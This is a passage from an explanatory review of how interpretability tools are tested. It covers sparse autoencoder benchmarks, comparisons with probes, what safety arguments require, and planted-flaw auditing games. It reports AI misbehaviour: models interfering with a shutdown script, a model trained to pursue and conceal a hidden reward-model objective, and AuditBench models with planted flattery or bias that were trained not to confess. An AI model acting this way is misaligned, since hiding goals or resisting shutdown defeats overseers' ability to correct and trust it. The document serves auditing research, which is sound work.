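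One likely reason is that text has a structure of its own, which a random network can preserve. For example, an SAE may find a feature that fires only on the word "because", and a language model can easily describe this feature and predict where it will fire. Heap and colleagues measured how concentrated each feature's activations were on a few tokens. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in the random copies. So the SAEs found something extra in the trained models that the average score didn't reflect.

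Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. One version fixed the feature directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder, which determines which inputs activate each feature. A third let the directions change but kept them close to their random starting points. They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on several measures, including explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

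They also tested causal editing with an existing benchmark called RAVEL. Researchers copy some feature values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The explained variance figures below are for one SAE design and the editing scores for another:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Causal editing |
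|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version with directions near random values also came close on automated interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This is fair, but that version is only loosely a random baseline, because its directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from where they started and its encoder could learn freely. The versions with a fixed part did clearly worse on both measures in the table, but they did better when the test was to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from one feature. With fixed random directions, accuracy was 0.70, the same as for the fully trained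 SAE. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

The same study tested reconstruction on artificial data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200, some much more common than others. They trained four designs of SAE, each with the right dictionary size and the right L0. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK found 43% of the true features and the other three found only 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Explained variance alone would not have revealed this difference. Real activations may not be sums of separate features, but if an SAE can't find features in data built from them, there is little reason to trust it on real activations.

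### SAEBench and its own reliability

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built SAEBench because most researchers were still judging new designs by reconstruction and sparsity. It combines loss recovered and automated interpretability with six measures of how well features isolate concepts people chose in advance. These include RAVEL, absorption and how well a single feature identifies a concept. For another, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data so that it confuses profession with gender, then remove the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

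They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the usual scores did not reliably predict the others. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail at once, did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0, but two other designs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. Larger dictionaries generally improved the two familiar scores, loss recovered and automated interpretability, but they made absorption worse in every design, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

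The newer measures also had problems. Chanin (2026), who co-authored SAEBench, audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, using artificial activations made from 16,384 known features to check whether SAEs with better scores had recovered those features more accurately. The measure based on recognising concepts from a few features passed this test reasonably well, but spurious correlation removal did not. At its default setting, which removes ten features, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. When Chanin removed 500 features, better SAEs tended to get worse scores (a rank correlation of −0.64). Scores on a related measure, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation at its default setting with how accurately the SAEs had recovered the known features.

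On a real language model, both measures fell during training when Chanin removed 500 features, as if training had made the SAEs worse. Matryoshka SAEs had done best on five measures, including these two. They still lead on the other three, so a weaker form of SAEBench's main conclusion holds.

The audit also suggests why the old scores are hard to give up. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and calculated 34 scores, counting different settings of a measure separately. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the best-scoring version changed from one training run to the next. Reconstruction error is precise enough to detect small design changes, whether or not they matter, so researchers can report progress on it. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, in *Scaling Laws for SAE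 Training Data*, still rely on reconstruction and interpretability scores to show that SAEs can learn from repeated data without getting worse.

### Competition with simpler methods

All these scores compare one SAE with another. In 2025, several teams asked whether SAEs were better than other tools at tasks that people outside interpretability might care about.

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on two public collections, one of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wording designed to make a model comply with something it would otherwise refuse. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for a count of its words. The final test used other collections and other jailbreaks, with 3,850 prompts in total. The researchers expected SAEs to help because a probe limited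 to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns that don't hold in new data.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An ordinary linear probe on the activations reached 1.0 on familiar data and more than 0.999 on the new collections. Probes that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar data but noticeably worse on the new collections. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

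They also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. Compared with probes trained on the original activations, these lost less than 0.002 AUC on familiar data but 0.048 on the new collections. The SAE had evidently discarded information that the probe needed to recognise unfamiliar cases, and its average reconstruction error did not reveal this.

An AUC of 0.999 left SAEs almost no room to do better, so this experiment could only show whether they did as well. Smith and colleagues also admitted that they were no longer sure even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They said that this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans, but together with negative results from other teams, it led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

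One of those teams, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data, and they compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. This procedure guards against trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best final result, which may have won by luck.

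With plenty of training data, the practitioner picked SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without them. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, or gave up to half the examples the wrong label. On average, SAEs did not improve results in any of these conditions.

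SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary ones on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with the text in another language at test time. The SAE probe's eight features included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one whose automatic description was "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the living-room feature raised the AUC by 0.024. The descriptions helped to find a fault in the probe, but the fault came from using the SAE.

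*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a stronger baseline. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

SAEs had similar trouble with steering. To make a model write about cake, for example, a researcher can add the direction of a "cake" feature to its activations, or just prompt it to. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared such methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that prompting and further training often steer models better than interpretability methods do. Chanin adds that SAEs also steered less well than a simple vector computed from labelled examples, the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't.

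A few comparisons favoured SAEs. In one study, removing SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled examples were scarce. Anthropic researchers found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology, where the probes could use information from the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that other probes can use the whole prompt too, and that SAEs don't consistently beat them. Smith and colleagues thought most of the remaining successes came from niche or contrived settings. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where SAEs win.

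By December 2025, the DeepMind team regarded its earlier focus on reconstruction and sparsity as a serious tactical error. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had found designs with lower error, but it couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low would be low enough. It judged that it would have made much faster progress by testing SAEs on practical tasks from the start. (A later section covers the team's wider change of approach.)

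### Finding what nobody was looking for

The best defence of SAEs is that these comparisons tested them on the wrong kind of problem. An SAE needs no labels, so its features may point to something unexpected, whereas a probe needs labelled examples and can find only what somebody has already thought of.

Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their own data when they looked for the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests. One of the strongest features seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have learned to recognise punctuation instead of harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, in which the linear probe outperformed the SAE. The probe's near-perfect score was therefore partly due to the SAE, which had helped expose the flaw.

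The DeepMind team still considers SAEs a powerful tool for this kind of discovery. It credits them with revealing that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping to uncover planning that the models had not put into words. SAEs have also helped find hidden goals in auditing games (see the section on planted flaws). But when researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a labelled dataset.

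Simpler methods are competitive here as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset faults by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe fired most strongly. Smith and colleagues accept that this would probably have worked for them too, but doubt they would have noticed the question marks if they had used only linear probes.

The features an SAE reveals may also depend on the training run. Chanin cites a study in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* mentions a feature, linked to refusing requests, that researchers found in chat data but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. A researcher who finds no worrying features in an SAE therefore can't conclude that the model has none.

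None of SAEBench's eight measures tests whether a sparse autoencoder helps researchers discover something they weren't already looking for. Six of them use concepts chosen in advance, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may miss insights that researchers gain by examining features. A fair test of discovery would need a model containing something hidden that somebody else knows about but the testers don't.

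## What safety arguments require of a success criterion

Most of the criteria so far measure some quality of an explanation, such as how convincing it is or how well it reconstructs an activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes five such qualities: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. But the review also says many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Another way to choose a criterion is to start from a job somebody wants done and work out what a test of it would have to measure.

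Safety researchers want interpretability for at least four jobs:

- finding a hidden goal, meaning an aim that a model pursues and conceals
- giving assurance that a model has no hidden goal
- predicting what a model will do in new situations
- finding the cause of a known failure

### Searching for a hidden goal

A tool is useful for this job if auditors find hidden goals more often, or sooner, with the tool than without it. So a test needs both a hidden goal to find and a comparison group that works without the tool. The tool may be excellent even if nine out of ten of its leads are wrong, provided each takes only an hour to check.

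The comparison group matters because auditors can learn a lot by talking to the model and reading what it writes. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially when the aim is to counter deceptive models. But a tool can be worth having even if it finds fewer hidden goals than reading outputs does. Suppose reading outputs misses 30 of 100 hidden goals and the tool misses 40. If the tool finds 18 of those 30, using both methods leaves only 12 undetected, but if it finds none of them, it adds nothing. Evaluations should therefore measure how many goals the tool finds that simpler methods miss.

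Hubinger (2021), in *Automating Auditing*, proposed a test of this kind for language models, based on a game that Olah's team at OpenAI had used to measure its progress. It has three players:

1. The judge states how the model should behave, for instance that it should complete text the way an average person on the internet would.
2. The attacker produces a model that breaks this rule, aiming for the worst violation that the auditor will overlook.
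3. The auditor examines the model's internals, without seeing its training data or the original model, and describes what is wrong.
4. The judge, who knows what the attacker did, scores the description.

Hubinger would let the auditor run the model on any input. Interpretability tools would then have to improve on ordinary testing, and attackers would have to plant flaws that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal. If attackers find this too hard, the rules could limit the auditor to inputs from Reddit, for example, and the flaw could affect only other text.

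He cares about such flaws because some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce. For example, a model could misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a certain enormous number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers couldn't find them to use as input. Testing therefore wouldn't expose the flaw, although examining the model's internals might.

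Hubinger contrasts the game with open-ended research, which shows what researchers' tools can do in the best case because they pick whatever they can explain well. In the game, the attacker chooses the problem, so the result is closer to the worst case.

Every model in the game has a flaw, so the auditor's score doesn't measure how often the same methods would raise a false alarm about a sound model. The attacker can also be mistaken about the flaw. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker removes all mention of transformer-based language models from the training data. The auditor discovers that the model still learned about BERT and only failed to learn the word "transformer". The judge gives the auditor a high score because the attacker had misdescribed the model.

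In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued for a broader engineering standard, under which an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful for predicting how a model will handle new inputs, guiding changes to the model, or replacing it with something simpler. He criticised Elhage and colleagues' neuron ratings for measuring how easily people could form a hypothesis rather than whether the hypothesis was useful. He also thought that quantitative measures weren't enough by themselves, and cited his own earlier work as an example of relying on proxies. He proposed benchmarks based on practical tasks, such as finding triggers that researchers had planted in an image classifier (see the next section).

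Casper also pointed out that most tools explain how a model handles the examples researchers give it. He expected the failures that are hardest to find, especially in deceptive systems, to come from inputs very different from the training data. A tool that only explains behaviour on an existing dataset can't find these failures, however accurate it is.

The engineering standard works well when the task has a visible result, such as finding or correcting a fault. It is harder to apply when the desired result is that there are no faults, because a perfect tool and a useless one would both find none.

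### Ruling one out

When auditors find a hidden goal, they can often confirm it by other means, for example by writing a prompt that makes the model act on it. When they find nothing, the value of the result depends on how often their tool misses things. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal and the tool never raises a false alarm:

| Share of hidden goals the tool finds | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
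|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 0.011% |

A tool that finds half of all hidden goals would be a great success for search. But if a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, finding nothing with the tool only lowers that chance to about 5%.

Showing that a tool rarely misses also takes many trials. If it misses a share m of hidden goals, the probability that it finds n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/m. To be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than one goal in 100, testers would need about 300 successes in a row. For one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. Even then, the result would apply only to hidden goals like the ones in the test.

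Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that interpretability is unlikely to provide this kind of assurance. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and used to believe the opposite. The usual argument for interpretability is that a sophisticated deceptive model can imitate good behaviour perfectly, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He accepts the point about behaviour but thinks the argument applies a double standard, because interpretability has equally deep problems. Its tools make errors, models mix many concepts in the same neurons, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily tell whether they missed it.

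He concludes that neither approach is likely to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, where "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because AI systems may soon do a great deal of interpretability research themselves. In the meantime, he wants developers to combine imperfect methods that fail in different ways. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, he said that even "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI" would be incredibly helpful. That standard is much easier to meet than one that requires ruling deception out.

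One commenter on Nanda's post thought this understated the case for looking inside models. If a safe model and a dangerous one give identical answers in every test, analyzing those answers further can't tell them apart. The commenter added that a model that behaves safely on every possible input is safe, so the problem arises only because testers can't try every input. Outputs alone may therefore be insufficient, but it doesn't follow that interpretability can fill the gap.

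*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) observes that safety tests use categories people can name in advance, such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. These categories may describe a model's behavior without matching the internal variables that cause it. An auditor who searches for a "deception" feature could then find nothing, even in a model that deceives, because the model has no single feature of that kind.

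### How much understanding would be enough?

Some people think assurance is possible, but only with nearly complete understanding. Another commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run their explanation in place of the model. Any deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1% would not run, so nobody would need to find it.

If a safety argument depends on replacing the model with something people understand, the explanation must work as a program and perform nearly as well as the original, or developers will have little reason to use it. The closest existing measurement is the loss of a model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) inserted. OpenAI's SAE made GPT-4 much worse by that measure, and inserting it was only one small step towards replacing the model.

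Replies to the comment raised two objections. One was that no explanation had accounted for more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. (Such percentages depend heavily on the measure, as they did for the indirect-object circuit.) The other was that an explanation built from SAE features could include unwanted mechanisms, since the features may not mean quite what researchers think and their exact activation strengths may contain further information.

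If developers keep using the original model, a score of 99.9% could be far too low. If a model behaves deceptively on one input in a million, an explanation that omits this behaviour could still predict the model correctly on 99.9999% of inputs. The omission barely affects an average score, so a test for assurance has to assess the worst case.

A formal proof can establish how a model behaves on every possible input. Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs*, call proofs the highest standard of trustworthiness for explanations. The crudest way to prove something about a model's behaviour is to run the model on every possible input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. Someone who understands how the model works may be able to cover many inputs with one argument, so a shorter proof is evidence of better understanding. Proofs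 are hard to apply to safety because they need an exact claim. "The model outputs the largest number in the list" is easy to state formally, but there is no agreed formal statement of "the model has no hidden goal".

Developers deciding whether to release a model can't wait for a proof that it is safe, so they may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) proposes using interpretability as one source of that evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) accept that every safety case contains simplifications, but want its writers to identify them and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. They warn that moving from everyday reliability to the level expected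 in aviation takes vastly more evidence. By this standard, a clean result might justify a small trial but be far too weak to justify giving a model control of a power grid.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a target between searching for problems and providing assurance of safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that Anthropic wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His long-term hope is a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing many kinds of problem, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would use it alongside other methods, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. Amodei didn't say that interpretability was the only way to detect deception, and Nanda corrected his own post to acknowledge this.

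The word "most" makes the target hard to test, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems. Testers can plant problems instead, but then the result depends on which ones they choose. A tool could also find nine problems out of ten and miss the only one that could cause a catastrophe. The target was still far off in 2025, by Amodei's own figures. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

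### Predicting new behaviour and explaining known failures

A fair test of prediction requires researchers to apply their explanation to situations unlike those they used to develop it, and to record their predictions before anyone runs the model. Other people must also make predictions from the model's past behaviour alone, for comparison, because somebody who has read a thousand of a model's conversations can probably guess how the next ordinary one will go. The informative cases are those where the internal evidence and the past behaviour lead to different predictions.

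In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues illustrate why the situations must be new. They imagine a model that must choose a masculine or feminine form when it translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. It chooses the masculine, and researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and both descriptions fit the data perfectly. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. Researchers can tell which description is right only by testing the model on unfamiliar sentences, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

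Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to meet three standards, each of which they connect with a practical use. Claims should be falsifiable, so that engineers can use them to correct known faults. They should be reproducible, so that auditors can detect faulty reasoning behind answers that look fine. And they should be predictive, so that developers can anticipate failures nobody has seen yet. They rate four families of methods:

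| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that experts have chosen and then bases its answer on them, so an expert can correct a wrong estimate and see the answer change. In one case, these corrections significantly improved a model that assessed knee arthritis from X-rays. But the concepts seldom transfer to other tasks, which helps explain the lower ratings in the other columns.

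The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and a whole family of methods may be too broad to rate with one word. An edge detector gives the same picture every time, so consistency alone doesn't show that a method reveals anything about a model. More importantly for assurance, all three standards apply only to the claims a method makes, so a method could meet all three and still miss half of a model's mechanisms.

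Finding the cause of a known failure is less demanding in this respect, because researchers only need to compare a few explanations of one event and don't have to understand the rest of the model. If an explanation is right, removing the supposed cause should stop the failure, and removing other things should not.

Nanda told Wiblin about some models that had interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, apparently to protect themselves. His team read the reasoning that a model wrote out as it worked and found that it seemed confused. It had instructions to finish ten maths problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle to that task. When the team changed the instructions to tell the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting. It also allowed the shutdown when they said they would then delete it and replace it with a better model, as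 long as they asked it to let this happen.

The team had found the cause without looking at the model's activations. To show that an interpretability tool helps with this job, researchers would need to test it on failures they can't explain by reading the model's reasoning and varying its instructions. Such failures may be getting more common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A comparison between interpretability and reading outputs can therefore go out of date when a new model appears.

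### When a measure becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In interpretability, researchers may improve their methods' scores without improving the methods, as happened when SAEs gained sparsity by leaving pigs out of the "mammal" feature. Casper similarly thought that judging methods by intuition would favour those that explain simple mechanisms over those that could solve hard safety problems.

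Developers may also use a tool to decide which models to train or release. Suppose a tool misses 10% of deceptive models, and a developer keeps retraining a model until one passes the tool's test. If every retrained model is deceptive and the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of the first ten will pass. Repeated retraining therefore makes a miss likely, even though the tool's miss rate for each model is still 10%.

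Training a model directly on the tool's output puts even more pressure on the tool. Hubinger proposes something similar. He would reward models for being transparent during training so that deception never develops, because he doubts that anybody could detect a deceptive model once training has produced it. He recognises that training might instead produce a model that satisfies the measure of transparency without being transparent. He hopes that a strengthened version of the model could supply a signal that is harder to fool. Olah preferred to keep interpretability out of training and use it as an independent check.

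A tool that developers use to select or train models needs a tougher test than one they use once at the end. Testers should measure how often it misses hidden goals in models already selected or trained to pass it. Simpler methods, such as asking models about their goals, need the same test. A commenter on Nanda's post worried that asking works well in research partly because nobody has trained those models very hard to seem harmless. Companies put far more effort into how their products appear, so comparisons on research models may overstate how well reading outputs works.

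Proofs are an exception because a valid proof remains valid however hard somebody worked to get it. Gibson and colleagues even list the ability to optimise for a measure as a reason to have one. But people can still choose to prove a convenient claim instead of the one that matters.

### Testing tools for models that don't exist yet

Many safety researchers worry most about models more capable than today's, but they can test their tools only on existing models. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that researchers might learn to recognise signs of deception in past models, and then a new model might deceive in a different way. Larger models may represent different things internally, and more capable ones may understand the tools well enough to work around them.

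Good results on a current model are therefore limited evidence that a method will work on the next one. When a commenter mentioned a probe that had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models. He thought that level of confidence might be possible for a well-studied model in a well-studied setting.

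Researchers can test part of this problem directly by developing a tool on one generation of models and measuring how well it works on the next without adjusting its settings. If it fails, they can check how much new data it needs to work again. This would measure how well tools handle the kinds of change that have already happened, but not how well they would work on a model that tries to defeat them.

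Another approach is to use proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the eventual goal, as Google DeepMind's team recommends in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda's more modest aims also require less extrapolation. He thinks a tool would be worth the investment if it helped developers catch dangerous behaviour in the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, even if it stopped working after that.

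## Tests with deliberately planted flaws

A proxy task needs a checkable answer, and researchers can supply one by training a fault into a model. They confirm that the fault works, then give the model to investigators without telling them what is wrong with it. The score is how often the investigators find the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues did something similar with their wolf and husky classifier, and Hubinger proposed turning the idea into a contest.

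This supplies a ground truth that most earlier tests lacked. If investigators report that a classifier labels any picture containing a fork as a cicada, the people who planted the fault know whether that is right. They know less about how the model produces the error, because training still decides which internal parts carry it. The test can therefore grade a diagnosis but not an account of the mechanism. (The hand-designed circuits described earlier do have known mechanisms, but they are much simpler.)

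### Backgrounds, hospital tags and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier distinguished empty skies from empty forests 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers then tested whether 15 saliency-map methods would show this.

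The results depended on which map counted as correct. One version gave the whole background equal weight and the animal none. On a scale where 1 means identical, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to this map, but VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which had done so well in ROAR, scored below 0.08. A more lenient version adjusted the weights using a map of the background alone, and every method scored at least 0.78. Even with a planted flaw, it isn't obvious how a correct map should distribute weight across a background such as the sky.

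In one study, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the second model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Testers firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong.

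In real use, nobody tells the investigator which signal to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with classifiers that estimate age from hand X-rays. They added a hospital's tag to the X-rays of children before puberty, so the classifier could identify this group by the tag. In other versions, the signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to the group associated with that signal more than 85% of the time.

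When an X-ray contained the tag, saliency maps of the faulty model resembled a map that marked only the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method. Maps of a sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the model used it. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for both models, as one might expect from a method that behaves like an edge detector. On X-rays without the tag, the maps did not clearly show that the model was faulty, and no method reliably revealed the blur.

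In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues told one group about the possible signals and left the other group uninformed. These are the median ratings for a faulty dog-breed classifier, where 5 means "definitely recommend":

| Explanation shown | Not told about the signals | Told about the signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
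| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made the uninformed group more cautious, but not cautious enough to reject the model. Only people who knew about the signals and were shown the importance of named concepts rejected it. A tool can therefore seem much more useful in a test than it would be in practice if the investigators already know what to look for.

### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

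Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults that an ordinary test set wouldn't reveal. These faults, called trojans, were trained into an image classifier so that it would give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared. Four of the twelve triggers were small patches, such as a smiley meant to make the classifier label any picture "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which triggered the label "cicada". The patches and styles worked 82–100% of the time, and the objects 31–43%.

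One study first tested 16 saliency methods on pictures that contained a patch. Most of the methods struggled to locate the patch more accurately than an edge detector did. Even an accurate saliency map would be of little use to an investigator who already had such pictures.

The main test used nine methods that create images from scratch to push the classifier towards a chosen answer. For "cicada", a good method should produce an image resembling a fork. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People picked the right answer no more than half the time with any single method, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing people all nine methods' images gave the best overall result, but the gain was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues still recommend combining methods, because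 it was hard to predict which would work for each trigger.

Choosing from a list of eight options is also easier than real debugging, where somebody has to think of "fork" unprompted. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that gave no such list for four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four. One of these two also beat the previous best score of 49% on the original twelve, although styles remained very hard to find.

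Both successful entries compared the faulty classifier with a clean one. This is a large advantage, since a difference between the two probably comes from the planted fault. If a flaw arises during ordinary training, investigators may have no clean copy of the model for comparison.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted something closer to what safety researchers fear. Their 2025 auditing game used a language model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the training worked:

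1. The model read documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. Others could do damage, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

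To win, a team had to find the objective behind all the odd behaviours. Noticing just one of them, such as the chocolate, was not enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted flaw. That count doesn't measure how much any one tool contributed, and people who know the answer can't repeat the test. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each test without knowing the answer.

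Their results suggest that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped mainly by leading the agents to the training data. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the SAE may have been essentially a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

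An ordinary search can do the same job. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the text from the first stage of training, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages. A hidden goal that arose by accident might not come from any such documents. These experiments all used AI agents, so they don't settle what made the difference for the human teams.

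### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

AuditBench provides a broader basis for judging tools than one model with one hidden objective. It contains 56 versions of an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which between them have 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

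Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it and with invented documents that describe it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, but a model good at hiding its aims wouldn't. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess. One method taught the models to imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated each investigation 16 times. These are some of the average success rates:

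| Extra tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| None (chat only) | 35.5 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing tool | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. In text completion, for example, the model continues raw text outside the chat format, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide in conversation. A helper model writes many varied prompts for each tool, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the three tools did no better than chat alone. The ranking therefore reflects how well each tool was implemented as well as what it can reveal.

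Five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and taught to imitate evasive answers. They made little difference when the behaviour came from demonstrations. When training had penalised confessions, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

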